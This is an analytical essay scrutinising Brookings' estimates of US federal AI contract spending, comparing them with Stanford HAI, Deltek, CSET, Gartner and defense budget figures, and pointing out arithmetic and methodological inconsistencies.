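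"Permission" would be a more accurate word than "appetite" because a ceiling shows how much an official may order. The official can set it high at little cost, since the government has to pay only the guaranteed minimum. A ceiling can also understate interest, as the records of the Defense Department's agreements with frontier AI companies show. The measure can put a tentative interest at $15 million and a $200 million agreement at $2 million, so it is too erratic for comparing agencies' plans.

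The authors also sometimes confuse the two measures. Larson and colleagues interpreted the large new vehicles as a shift "from experimentation to implementation", although their data showed no money committed under those vehicles. In their June 2026 article, Denford and colleagues gave the 2024 obligations as $355 million, which is the potential value of the 2022 batch. The 966% growth rate printed beside it fits only the correct figure of $675 million.

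The 2026 report does not return to the 251 empty vehicles from 2024, but a researcher could use them to test the appetite argument directly. Identification numbers link orders to vehicles, so the researcher could look up how much agencies have ordered under each one since 2023. If most of the $4.14 billion has turned into orders, potential value is a useful early signal. If most of the vehicles are still empty, the same doubt applies to much of the $91.8 billion.

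## How fast federal AI spending grew

Denford and colleagues calculate that obligations grew 966% between the 2024 and 2026 batches, from $675 million to $7.2 billion, and that potential value grew 1,912%, from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The obligation totals show a 10.7-fold increase, or growth of about 967%. The percentage for potential value matches only with the more exact 2024 total of $4.561 billion, which they evidently used.

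The 2024 and 2026 totals cover very different periods. The 2024 totals include every AI contract the researchers had found since October 2016, a span of about seven years. The 2026 totals appear to include only the latest two and a half years. A fair comparison would include only new contracts and adjust for the length of time each set covers. Depending on the method, obligations grew between threefold and seventeenfold.

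### Running totals and new contracts

The 2024 figures are running totals that include the first batch. Without it, they fall to $414 million in obligations and $4.206 billion in potential value.

If the $7.2 billion contains no older contracts, growth should be measured from $414 million. Obligations under new contracts then grew to 17.4 times their earlier level, an increase of about 1,640%, and potential value grew to 21.8 times its earlier level. The authors' starting point was too high because it included older contracts, so they understated the growth.

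The mismatch matters more for some individual agencies. Denford and colleagues report that the potential value of NASA's AI contracts fell from $47 million to $45 million. But most of the $47 million came from the first batch, in which NASA held 11% of the $355 million in potential value, or about $39 million. Larson and colleagues said that NASA's total had grown by 25% to 30%, which puts its new contracts in the 2024 batch at roughly $8 million to $11 million. The $45 million is at least four times that. By the same reasoning, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had about $6 million in new contracts in the 2024 batch, so its $138 million in 2026 is more than 20 times as much, while Denford and colleagues reported an increase of 448%.

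All of this assumes that the 2026 batch contains only new contracts, as its dates and the drop in NASA's contract count suggest. However, Brookings has revised its counts downward before. The 2022 report attributed 17% of the 474 contracts in sector 54, or about 81, to HHS. The 2024 report attributed 49 to HHS, even though its figures were running totals.

Two other details suggest a running total. Denford and colleagues explain that the Smithsonian left the list of agencies because its only contract had apparently been cancelled. If the list covered only new contracts, the Smithsonian would have dropped off just by not signing another one. In their June article, Denford and colleagues also compared the 1,743 contracts with 961 for 2024, and the 2024 figure is certainly a running total.

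Whether the 2026 figures include the earlier contracts makes little difference to growth in dollars. If all the earlier contracts are included, subtracting them leaves about $6.5 billion in new obligations, which is 15.8 times the previous batch's $414 million instead of 17.4 times. The number of new contracts would fall much more, from 1,743 to 782.

### Batches of different lengths

A batch that covers more months includes more contracts even when agencies buy at a steady pace. The 2026 batch covers 30 months, while the 2024 batch covers 20 months by the dates in the 2026 report and 12 by those in the 2024 report. The table shows how much the growth in obligations depends on the time periods used.

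| Comparison | 2024 batch | 2026 batch | Later figure ÷ earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals as published | $675 million | $7.2 billion | 10.7 |
| New contracts only | $414 million | $7.2 billion | 17.4 |
| New contracts per month (20 and 30 months) | $20.7 million | $240 million | 11.6 |
| New contracts per month (12 and 30 months) | $34.5 million | $240 million | 7.0 |

For potential value, the four ratios are 20.1, 21.8, 14.6 and 8.7.

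It is unclear which dates are right. The first report came out in September 2022 and covered "the last five years", which fits a first batch ending in August 2022 better than one ending in January 2022. But the 2026 report refers specifically to the contracts' effective dates, so its authors may have gone back to the records and corrected the earlier description.

Obligations roughly tripled every year whether the 20-month or the 12-month batch is used, so the dates matter less for the yearly rate than for the total increase. With the 20-month batch, the midpoints of the two batches are 25 months apart, and an 11.6-fold rise over that period is a factor of 3.2 per year. With the 12-month batch, the midpoints are 21 months apart, and a sevenfold rise is a factor of 3.0 per year.

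Even the monthly figures probably exaggerate the growth, because a longer batch includes older contracts, and agencies have had more time to commit money to those. If agencies signed five-year contracts at a steady pace and committed the money evenly, they would have committed 25% of the value of a 30-month batch by its last day, compared with about 17% for a 20-month batch and 10% for a 12-month one. Obligations per month in the 30-month batch would be 1.5 times as high as in the 20-month batch and 2.5 times as high as in the 12-month one, even though agencies were buying at the same pace throughout.

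Dividing out this effect reduces the 11.6 to 7.7 and the 7.0 to 2.8. These are low estimates, since agencies commit much of the money under small contracts on the day they sign. The correction should also be smaller if Leadership Connect copied the amounts long after the 2024 batch closed, because agencies would have had extra time to add obligations to those contracts.

Obligations almost certainly rose, but the published figures don't show by how much. Every comparison above shows at least a near-tripling. The growth would disappear only if the 2024 batch covered the shortest possible period, agencies committed money slowly, and the share of AI purchases found by the keyword search nearly tripled. Each of these is possible, but all three together seem unlikely. A smaller change in wording could still remove much of the growth. If the search found twice as large a share of AI purchases in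 the 2026 batch, the lowest estimate would fall from 2.8 times to 1.4 times.

One outside count gives a reason to take the wording problem seriously. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from Deltek's market research service, puts federal AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion over those three budget years, with growth of only 6%. The 2024 Brookings batch falls entirely within that period on either set of dates, and its new contracts had just $414 million in obligations. Deltek's total covers a longer time and may include orders under older contracts, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Brookings search seems to have found only a small part of what Deltek counts as AI spending. A search that starts from a small part of the market can show very fast growth just by finding more of it.

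### More contracts and larger contracts

Agencies signed 489 new AI contracts in the 2024 batch and 1,743 in the 2026 batch, or 3.6 times as many, if the later number is not a running total. The average obligation per contract rose 4.9-fold, from about $850,000 to $4.1 million. Together, these increases account for the 17.4-fold rise in total obligations, with contract size contributing more than the number of contracts. The average potential value per contract rose from $8.6 million to $53 million.

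A few very large agreements can raise these averages a great deal while most contracts stay small. The published text gives no medians, so the growth in average size might reflect either a general move to bigger AI projects or a handful of big deals.

Denford and colleagues' claim of "explosive growth in the number of contracts" is the weakest part of their case for growth. Agencies went from 24 new contracts a month to 58 if the 2024 batch covers 20 months, but only from 41 to 58, a 43% rise, if it covers 12. If the 1,743 contracts are a running total, agencies signed about 26 new ones a month in the latest period. That would be close to the earlier rate of 24, or more than a third below the rate of 41.

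The number of agencies with AI contracts also grew slowly, from 23 to 28. But agencies outside the Defense Department signed many more contracts than the published comparison suggests. In the 2024 batch, the Defense Department had 403 of the 489 new contracts and other agencies had 86. In the 2026 batch, other agencies had 424. The potential value of other agencies' contracts rose about sevenfold, from $152 million in new contracts to roughly $1.1 billion, while the Defense Department's rose about 22-fold.

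### Defense and industry figures that do not add up

Denford and colleagues report that the potential value of the Defense Department's contracts rose by 1,605% from 2024, to $90.7 billion. The 2024 figure was $4.323 billion, so the increase was about 2,000%. The error may come from an older calculation, since the department's 2024 total was about 1,607% of its 2022 total of $269 million. If Denford and colleagues used that number by mistake, they described the wrong period and also forgot to subtract 100% to get the increase.

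Dawson and colleagues repeated the mistake in their summary for IBM, which also gives the 1,605% figure, and the Brookings report ends with the remark that "we may not see 1,600% growth in our next report". Readers could easily take 1,600% for the growth of total federal AI spending, although it matches neither of the two headline rates.

Two other percentages in the same passage are wrong. The authors say that the Defense Department's potential value rose by 1,568% between 2022 and 2024, but their dollar figures give 1,507%, close to the 1,500% in the 2024 report. For HHS, the rise from $27 million to $138 million is 411%, not 448%. Rounding cannot explain either difference. The authors understated the latest defense growth and overstated the other two rates, so carelessness is a better explanation than an attempt to exaggerate.

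The breakdown by type of work has a more serious problem, because its four obligation figures are the same ones Larson and colleagues published two years earlier. Denford and colleagues write that obligations in sector 54, professional services, grew from $219 million under "existing" contracts (those of the first batch) to $366 million under "new" ones, and that obligations in sector 51, information, grew from $5 million to $17 million. The potential values of new contracts in the two sectors, $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion, also match.

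These cannot be the figures for the 2026 batch if the rest of the report is right. The two sectors would have only $383 million of the $7.2 billion in obligations, or about 5%, and a similar share of potential value. Yet the next lines of the report put their combined share of federal AI spending at 98%. That number also matches the 2024 batch, in which sectors 54 and 51 held $4.127 billion of the $4.206 billion in new potential value, or 98.1%. The report seems to have updated the headline totals but not the paragraph that follows them.

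The report also has a separate table of results by industry code, so the mistake may affect only the text. But Dawson and colleagues rely on the text in their later summary, where they cite the 98% and infer that the market is growing "within a narrow band of technical and advisory services". The repeated figures aren't evidence for this, or for the claim that the type of spending has stayed about the same since 2022. The inference may still be true, because professional services and software are the obvious categories for AI contracts and could well account for most of the $91.8 billion.

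The June article by Denford and colleagues contains a simpler error: it gives the wrong starting point for obligations, $355 million. Anyone who calculated growth from that figure would get 1,928%, which is twice the rate in the article and easy to confuse with the 1,912% growth in potential value.

### The changed 2022 baseline

The first batch has changed more than any other part of the series. Brookings originally valued its sector 54 contracts alone at more than $1 billion, but the later reports give their potential value as $311 million. That is a drop of at least two-thirds, and 191 of the 663 contracts are also missing from the later reports.

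Larson and colleagues still credited 69 of the remaining contracts to AI Solutions, the aerospace company whose name probably caused the matches. If they were trying to remove contracts that had nothing to do with AI, they missed the most suspicious ones. They also did more than delete records. In the original report, NASA and HHS together had 1.5% of the value in sector 54, or around $15 million if the total was just over $1 billion. In the revised batch, they had 17% of $355 million, or about $60 million. Their combined value seems to have risen while the total fell, although contracts in other sectors could explain part of the rise.

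The authors may also have changed what they were measuring. The 2022 report referred to "expenditures" and "contract value" without separating obligations from potential value, a distinction that first appeared in 2024. But this would not explain the discrepancy by itself, because potential value is normally larger than obligations, and the revised potential value is still only about a third of the original $1 billion.

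The growth reported in 2024 depends heavily on the baseline. Larson and colleagues calculated that potential value had risen by almost 1,200%, from $355 million to $4.561 billion. If the first batch had been worth $1 billion, the new $4.206 billion would have increased the total by roughly 420%. If the $1 billion was money obligated, the 2024 batch would have raised it by 41%, compared with the reported increase of over 150%.

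The change also affects the 966% figure, because the first batch is part of the $675 million. With $1 billion in older obligations, the 2024 total would have been about $1.4 billion and growth to 2026 would have been around 410%. Comparing new contracts with new contracts avoids this problem, because the $414 million covers only the second batch and doesn't depend on the value of the first.

Even the 2024 growth rates compare a running total with its own first part. The total rose from $261 million to $675 million, so the second batch of obligations was 159% of the size of the first, or 59% larger. But the first batch covered about five years and the second at most 20 months. Monthly obligations in the second batch were therefore five times as high using the 2026 report's dates and eight times as high using the 2024 report's. Spread over the longer gap between the first two batches, that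 is growth of about 60% to 100% a year. The later tripling would therefore be a real acceleration, if the revised baseline is sound and the search worked equally well each time.

### The comparison with world AI spending

Denford and colleagues compare their results with a forecast that world AI spending would grow by 44% in 2026. They have since interpreted the comparison in two ways. In the June article, they conclude that federal AI spending is growing faster than spending in the rest of the world, but in the IBM summary, Dawson and colleagues say that the federal surge "mirrors global trends".

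In January 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that world AI spending would rise 44%, from $1.757 trillion in 2025 to $2.528 trillion in 2026. That is growth over one calendar year, while the 966% is growth between two batches of contracts whose midpoints are about two years apart, so comparing the two percentages directly exaggerates the gap. At 44% a year, world spending would slightly more than double in 25 months. The comparable federal figure is the 11.6-fold rise in obligations per month.

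The federal rate is still much higher, but it is based on Brookings figures for commitments and ceilings on government contracts, while Gartner estimates what buyers spend on AI products and services. A new ten-year ceiling can enter the Brookings data in a single day. Gartner also counts much that a search for "AI" in contract descriptions would miss. Gartner (2025) attributed much of the expected growth to AI built into smartphones and PCs. If a federal agency buys laptops with AI chips, the purchase may belong in Gartner's total, but the contract description probably just mentions laptops.

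The buyers also differ. Infrastructure such as servers, chips and networks makes up 54% of Gartner's 2026 total. Gartner (2026) said in May that technology companies and hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centers, had driven most of the spending so far. A company like Microsoft can spend billions on servers and then sell computing time to a federal agency. The 44% is therefore mainly a forecast of how fast the AI industry is building its own capacity, and it is of little use in judging how fast a customer like the Army should be buying from that industry.

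Leaving infrastructure out of the world figure barely changes its growth rate. In Gartner's January table, AI services and AI software together rise from $723 billion to $1.041 trillion, also a 44% increase. This removes servers from the comparison, but the world figure still covers yearly spending by every kind of buyer.

Small totals can grow by huge percentages. The smallest market in Gartner's table, AI data, was worth $827 million in 2025, not far from the $675 million starting point for federal obligations in the Brookings analysis. Gartner expected that market to reach $3.1 billion in 2026, up 277%, while the whole world market grew by 44%, or $771 billion. Federal spending can therefore grow fast from a low base while the government remains a minor customer. The $7.2 billion works out at about $2.9 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of Gartner's 2026 total.

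Gartner raised its forecast for growth in global AI spending in 2026 to 47% on 19 May, one day after the Brookings report appeared, and to 49.5% by September (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). It also raised its estimate of 2025 spending, from about $1.5 trillion in September 2025 to $1.76 trillion four months later. In November 2026, Gartner forecast another 47.5% rise in 2027, to $4 trillion. None of these changes is large enough to affect the comparison with federal growth in the hundreds of percent.

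Total federal contracting is a better comparison because the buyer and the kind of commitment are the same. According to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026), the government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025. That was $17.8 billion, or about 2.3%, more than the year before after inflation, so a general rise in contracting cannot explain the increase in AI obligations. At $2.9 billion a year, the contracts Brookings counted would be less than 0.4% of the fiscal 2025 total.

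## Other estimates of federal AI spending

Other researchers have counted federal AI spending from similar records and reached very different totals. The most detailed count is in the policy chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, part of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The chapter puts US public investment in AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Most of it went to grants, which agencies award to support outside work such as university research.

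| | Grants | Contracts | OTAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2013 to 2024 | $15.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.65 billion |
| 2024 alone | $5.05 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Number of awards | 22,364 | 3,347 | 185 |
| Median award | $304,000 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Average award | $710,000 | $1.17 million | $3.53 million |

The Brookings series covers contracts and possibly OTAs, so it leaves out grants, which made up 86% of the federal AI money that Stanford HAI found for 2024 and nearly all of the recent growth. Subtracting each year's running total from the next shows that grants tripled from about $1.7 billion in 2021 to $5.05 billion in 2024. Contracts changed little, at $0.70 billion in 2021, $0.58 billion in 2022, $0.64 billion in 2023 and $0.69 billion in 2024.

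### How Stanford HAI counts an award

Stanford HAI adds up obligations, so its totals are best compared with the $7.2 billion in the Brookings headline, not the $91.8 billion. It keeps its European figures separate from the American ones for much the same reason, since European records of umbrella agreements usually give a ceiling instead of actual spending.

Stanford HAI counts spending on each federal award from the point where AI first appears in the award's records. An award can run for years, and each change that adds or removes money has its own record. In earlier editions, the researchers counted an award's whole history if any record mentioned AI. According to the appendix to the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), they stopped because agencies had begun adding AI work to contracts and grants awarded years before, which inflated the estimates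 for earlier years.

Suppose an agency has committed $40 million since 2018 to a firm that runs its warehouses. In 2023 it adds $3 million for an AI system that predicts shortages, and in 2024 it adds $5 million for ordinary warehouse work. The old method would count all $48 million, most of it from years when the contract had nothing to do with AI. The new method would count only the $8 million committed from the AI addition onward, which still includes the $5 million for ordinary work.

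The researchers also ignore any money that an agency cancels within a year of the first AI record. If the agency in the example cancelled $4 million of unspent warehouse money in late 2023, subtracting it would make that year's AI spending negative. The drawback is that they also ignore AI money cancelled in the same period.

Stanford HAI found the awards by searching for many more terms than the two Brookings used. The researchers started with AI terms, some from a published vocabulary, then used a program to suggest others with similar meanings and reviewed the suggestions by hand. Two models then scored how likely each matching award was to concern AI. People read the awards that scored below 20% and all the high-value ones. These checks should remove most contracts that match only because of a vendor's name.

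The data are also incomplete. The contract and OTA records come from the federal procurement database and an academic dataset, and the grant records come from USAspending.gov. Stanford HAI cites a GAO finding that 49 agencies, with more than $5 billion in net outlays in fiscal year 2022, had not reported to that site.

### Comparing $0.69 billion a year with $7.2 billion in 30 months

The Brookings analysis found AI obligations of about $2.9 billion a year, more than four times the $0.69 billion in contracts that Stanford HAI found for 2024. Adding other transaction agreements (OTAs) raises the Stanford figure to $0.81 billion, still less than a third of the Brookings figure.

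The gap is especially odd because Brookings used to find less spending than Stanford HAI. Brookings found $675 million in obligations under contracts dated from October 2016 to September 2023, while Stanford's contract total for 2017 to 2023 is at least $2.75 billion, or four times as much. Brookings now finds four times Stanford's yearly rate, and a fixed difference between the two methods can't explain that reversal. Either agencies' purchases changed a great deal after 2024, or one of the counts began to include something new.

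Agencies may have started buying far more AI in 2025. Stanford HAI's figures stop at the end of 2024, about halfway through the 2026 Brookings batch. At the pace Stanford HAI measured, agencies would have committed roughly $0.85 billion in the first 15 months of the batch. That leaves about $6.35 billion for the last 15 months, or $5.1 billion a year, more than seven times the 2024 rate.

A jump of that size is possible but would be extraordinary. Some of the most obvious possible sources explain little of it. The records of the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and AIQ Phase each showed only about $2 million obligated, and the Brookings search probably missed the large orders under the Army's Palantir agreement. A 2025 budget law gave the Defense Department an extra $153.3 billion, but much of that money was obligated too late to appear in the Brookings data. According to Roll Call's *DOD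 spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026), the department obligated an estimated $60 billion of it from late July 2026 onward, about four months after the data end.

Counting whole contracts could also inflate the Brookings total, though probably not by much for the 2026 batch, which seems to contain only contracts dated after September 2023. Denford and colleagues apparently include everything obligated under a matching contract, while Stanford HAI leaves out money committed before a contract first mentions AI. Both methods count all of a contract's obligations if its original description mentions AI. The results differ only if an agency adds AI later and the Brookings search uses the newer description.

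Stanford HAI's manual review could make a bigger difference. If an agency commits $1 billion to running a computer network and the description lists AI among a dozen services, the Brookings search would count the full $1 billion, but a Stanford reviewer might reject the contract. A few cases like this could explain most of the gap. The average contract has $4.1 million in obligations in the 2026 Brookings batch and $1.17 million in the Stanford data. Either some very large general-purpose contracts or a real shift to bigger AI projects would produce that difference.

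The choice of search terms is a weaker explanation. Stanford HAI's longer list should find more contracts, as it seems to have done in earlier years. If officials who once wrote "machine learning" now write "AI", the Brookings search would find as many contracts as Stanford's, but not more.

### Deltek's larger count and CSET's smaller one

Deltek counted $5.6 billion in federal AI spending for fiscal years 2022 to 2024, which makes the Brookings figure look less extraordinary. Deltek's total averages about $1.9 billion a year, nearly three times what Stanford HAI found in contracts over almost the same period. On Deltek's broader measure, spending would have had to rise by only about 54% to reach the $2.9 billion a year in the 2026 Brookings batch.

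GovWin IQ gives some clues to why Deltek's total is so large. Agencies placed $3.5 billion of AI orders through Alliant 2, a government-wide contract for information technology services, and $1.0 billion through IAC MAC, a defense contract for research and analysis. Much of the money therefore went through general-purpose contracts whose own descriptions may not mention AI. Spending peaked in fiscal year 2023, partly because of extra orders under a defense program called Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services. A search for "AI" would not match the program's name, but it might match the descriptions of individual orders.

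The Brookings search may now capture more of these orders than it did in 2024. Deltek and Stanford HAI both found slow growth in the contract market just before the surge that Brookings reported. Deltek's total grew by 6% over the three years it covered, and Stanford HAI's contract figure rose by about 19% from 2022 to 2024.

CSET's older count with Govini was much lower, at $536 million since 2005, more than half of it spent in 2022. Stanford HAI's contract total had reached $2.58 billion by the end of that year, nearly five times as much, even though its data start eight years later. The gap between the two counts therefore predates the recent boom. CSET had only five contracts for 2023 when it published, so its data cannot help explain what happened after 2022.

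### Evidence that would explain the gap

The Brookings total is probably higher partly because agencies bought more AI in 2025 and early 2026, and partly because it includes large contracts that Stanford HAI would exclude or that earlier Brookings searches missed. One could work out how much each contributed from the contract records, but not from the published totals.

The dates of the obligations would test the idea of a surge. If agencies kept to the pace Stanford found until the end of 2024, only about $0.85 billion of the $7.2 billion should date from before 2025. If several billion dollars do, the surge cannot be the main explanation. Stanford HAI could also test this by extending its count to 2025. A total near $0.8 billion for contracts and OTAs would suggest that the two groups are counting different things, while one near $5 billion would support a surge.

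Comparing the two lists contract by contract would show the effect of the counting rules. If a contract is on both lists, the amounts should match unless one list leaves out earlier obligations. For contracts that only Brookings includes, someone could read the descriptions and judge whether the agency was buying AI. The comparison should start with the largest contracts, since a few of them may account for most of the money.

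Brookings could also run its current search over the period of its 2024 batch, counting only the money that agencies had committed by September 2023. The original search found about $414 million in obligations under new contracts. If the current search returned $2 billion for that period, much of the reported growth would come from a change in the data or the search. If it returned $414 million again, the evidence for a real increase in agencies' AI contracting would be much stronger, although officials might still be using the term more often.

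### Defense budget requests

A budget request is the amount an agency wants Congress to provide. Once Congress provides the money, the agency can spend it on staff, bases and its own laboratories as well as contracts. A single year's funding can also pay for contracts signed over several years. The defense budgets below can therefore show what the government plans to buy, but they can't meaningfully be added to contract obligations or be expected to match them.

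The Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems" in fiscal year 2026 (*Defense Budget Overview*, 2025). The category includes vehicles that a person steers remotely, although it is sometimes treated as an AI budget. According to Breaking Defense (2025), $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for systems on the water and $210 million for ground vehicles. Much of the cost of a drone is its airframe, engine and sensors, so the AI share is probably far below $13.4 billion. But the category also leaves out AI unrelated to vehicles, such as software that analyses intelligence reports.

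Congress did not vote on the $13.4 billion as one item because the money was spread over 348 budget lines, as Sherman (2025) reported in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. It is easier to see what Congress provided for the department as a whole. The request combined $848.3 billion in discretionary money, which comes from the yearly spending bills, with $113.3 billion in mandatory money, which comes from other laws. The department assumed Congress would provide the mandatory part through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

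Congress provided more than that. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, lists $857.6 billion in discretionary funding for fiscal year 2026 and a planned $151.5 billion in mandatory funding. These totals don't show how much of the autonomy request Congress funded.

The same book requests much larger sums for fiscal year 2027. It asks for $58.5 billion for AI and for a program that links sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The main parts are:

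- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", mostly large-scale computing infrastructure, to be spent over several years
- $6.8 billion to put AI into military platforms, systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for Palantir's Maven Smart System and a network that coordinates strikes
- $2.2 billion for research into AI techniques.

A separate $54.0 billion would pay for autonomous and remotely operated systems, four times the $13.4 billion requested the year before. The increase depends almost entirely on mandatory money, which supplies $39.2 billion of the total. Without it, the request would be $14.8 billion, about 10% more than in 2026. The AI request would also fall, to $12.5 billion, without its $46.0 billion in mandatory money.

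All of this mandatory money depends on another reconciliation law. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the total request at $350 billion, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Some of the programs previously had little or no funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that one office for autonomous systems would go from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year. A line for AI infrastructure would go from no funding in 2025 and 2026 to $4.2 billion, according to the website Defence Blog.

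The department's documents also group the drone money differently. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) gives $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", which includes the $39.2 billion for autonomous systems and $14.4 billion for defending against drones. Adding the $53.6 billion to the $54.0 billion would therefore count the $39.2 billion twice.

By mid-2026, Congress had not passed the defense spending bill for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Defense Department's $58.5 billion request was eight times the AI obligations that Brookings found over 30 months, but more than three-quarters of it depended on a law that the department assumed Congress would pass.

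A government-wide AI research budget would differ from both the defense requests and the contract totals. It would include the department's $2.2 billion for AI techniques and civilian research, much of which agencies fund through grants. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation supplied about 79% of the AI grant money that Stanford HAI found for 2024, or roughly $4.0 billion. That is the best available guide here to the size of civilian AI research funding, although it covers grants awarded, not agencies' research budgets.

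### AI's share of all federal contracts

Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026) puts the federal contract market at $810 billion in fiscal year 2025. The AI obligations in the Brookings data are about 0.36% of that total.

Estimates of total federal contract spending also differ, though by a much smaller percentage. An earlier Bloomberg Government analysis, *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026), found just over $808 billion in unclassified obligations, including $521 billion from the Defense Department. GAO's total was $793 billion, while Deltek's *After a Strong FY 2025, Defense and Aerospace Contracting is Poised for Future Growth* gives $834 billion. The highest and lowest totals differ by $41 billion, which is only about 5% but is 14 times the yearly AI obligations in the Brookings data.

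Bloomberg Government projected that federal contracting would pass $1 trillion in fiscal year 2026 for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). That would be at least 23% more than the year before. Agencies may have bought more AI as part of this increase, but the Brookings data cover only the first half of the fiscal year. If AI obligations stayed at $2.9 billion a year, their share of the total would fall below 0.3%.

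### The main measures compared

| Measure | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues, obligations | Money committed under contracts whose descriptions mention AI | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |
| Denford and colleagues, potential value | The most those contracts could be worth | September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion |
| Stanford HAI, contracts | Obligations after AI first appears in a contract | 2013 to 2024 | $3.9 billion |
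| Stanford HAI, OTAs | Obligations after AI first appears in an OTA | 2013 to 2024 | $0.65 billion |
| Stanford HAI, grants | Obligations after AI first appears in a grant | 2013 to 2024 | $15.9 billion |
| GovWin IQ | AI contract obligations | Fiscal years 2022 to 2024 | $5.6 billion |
| CSET | Spending under contracts that mention AI or machine learning | 2005 to early 2023 | $536 million |
| Department of Defense, autonomy request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion |
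| Department of War, AI request | AI and joint command and control | Fiscal year 2027 | $58.5 billion |
| Department of War, autonomy request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | Fiscal year 2027 | $54.0 billion |
| Bloomberg Government | All federal contracts | Fiscal year 2025 | $810 billion |
| Bloomberg Government projection, in Political Wire | All federal contracts | Fiscal year 2026 | Over $1 trillion |

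## The Defense Department's share

The Defense Department signed 1,319 of the 1,743 AI contracts in the 2026 batch, or 76%. Denford and colleagues put the potential value of its contracts, the most they could be worth, at $90.7 billion. That is 98.9% of the total, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all other agencies. The researchers' June article lists $197 million for the Department of Commerce, $138 million for the Department of Health and Human Services and $45 million for NASA. Some agencies had under $1 million, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with $890,000 and the National Archives with $110,000.

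The department's share of potential value rose from 76% in 2022 to 95% in 2024, while the number of agencies with AI contracts rose from 17 to 23 to 28. Denford and colleagues name three new agencies for 2026: the Executive Office of the President, the National Transportation Safety Board and the US Agency for International Development. Each had one contract worth less than $300,000.

The average Defense Department contract has a potential value of about $69 million, compared with $2.6 million at other agencies. The department's share of new contracts fell from 82% in the 2024 batch to 76% in the 2026 batch, while its share of new potential value rose from 96% to 98.9%.

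The Defense Department would account for most of the money even if its ceilings were heavily inflated. If it spent only a tenth of its $90.7 billion and every other agency spent its full amount, its share would still be 89%. The department also accounts for at least 85% of the $7.2 billion in obligations, the money already committed, because the other agencies can have committed no more than their full $1.1 billion.

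The keyword search is a more serious source of doubt, because one big defense computing contract that mentions AI in passing could be worth more than all the civilian contracts in the data combined.

### Defense's share of contracts and grants

The Defense Department accounted for 74% of the AI money in contracts and other transaction agreements (OTAs) in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, whose figures are based on committed money and a more careful search. But it awarded only about 2% of AI grants that year. Most of the grant money came from HHS and the National Science Foundation.

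The Defense Department received about 12% of the combined total in 2024, because grants were much larger than contracts and it received few of them. Its 74% of the $0.81 billion in contracts and OTAs is about $0.60 billion, and its 2% of the $5.05 billion in grants is about $0.10 billion. Together that is $0.70 billion out of $5.86 billion.

| What is counted | Period | Defense Department's share |
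|---|---|---|
| Potential value of AI contracts (Brookings) | September 2023 to March 2026 | 98.9% |
| Obligations under AI contracts (Brookings) | September 2023 to March 2026 | At least 85% |
| Number of AI contracts (Brookings) | September 2023 to March 2026 | 76% |
| AI contracts and OTAs, obligations (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 74% |
| AI contracts, OTAs and grants, obligations (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | About 12% |
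| AI grants alone, obligations (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | About 2% |

The 12% figure is probably out of date, because the Brookings data suggest that defense contracting grew quickly after 2024. If agencies now commit $2.9 billion a year to AI contracts, at least 85% of it through the Defense Department, and grants have stayed at their 2024 level, the department's share of the total would be roughly 32% to 38%. This calculation combines two methods that give different estimates of the contract market, so it is only an illustration, but even with the larger estimate the department would provide less than half of the money.

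The contract shares are most relevant to companies hoping to sell AI to the government. A comparison of which agencies fund AI in general should also include grants.

### AI use in civilian agencies

In their June article, Denford and colleagues interpret the gap between the Defense Department and the other 27 agencies as a sign that agencies differ in their capacity to adopt AI. The May report goes further and calls the others, in effect, a "rounding error". That is a fair description of their contract ceilings, but it understates how much they use AI.

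Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases, the tasks for which they use AI or plan to. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports more than 3,600 use cases across 41 agencies in 2025, which was 69% more than in 2024 and five times the roughly 700 in 2023. The inventories show that much federal AI use is civilian, but they can't be used to calculate the military share because the White House budget office exempts the Defense Department from listing its individual uses.

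The Department of Health and Human Services has about 445 use cases in its inventory, or 12% of the total, but only 0.15% of the potential value in the Brookings contract data. About a fifth of those uses support health and medical services, as do 166 uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Social Security Administration reported far fewer uses, but half of them help it deliver services or process benefits.

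At least 14 of the 41 agencies with reported uses had no AI contract in the Brookings data, assuming both counts define an agency the same way. Some may have bought AI under contracts whose descriptions did not mention it, and others may have built their own tools. Among fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details, 28% were developed entirely in-house.

The number of use cases is a crude measure, because a tool for summarising emails counts the same as a system that helps decide who receives benefits. Agencies report their own uses, and part of the growth probably reflects clearer instructions about what to report. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not been deployed. If the same proportion held for the rest, roughly 1,400 of the 3,600 were in regular operation.

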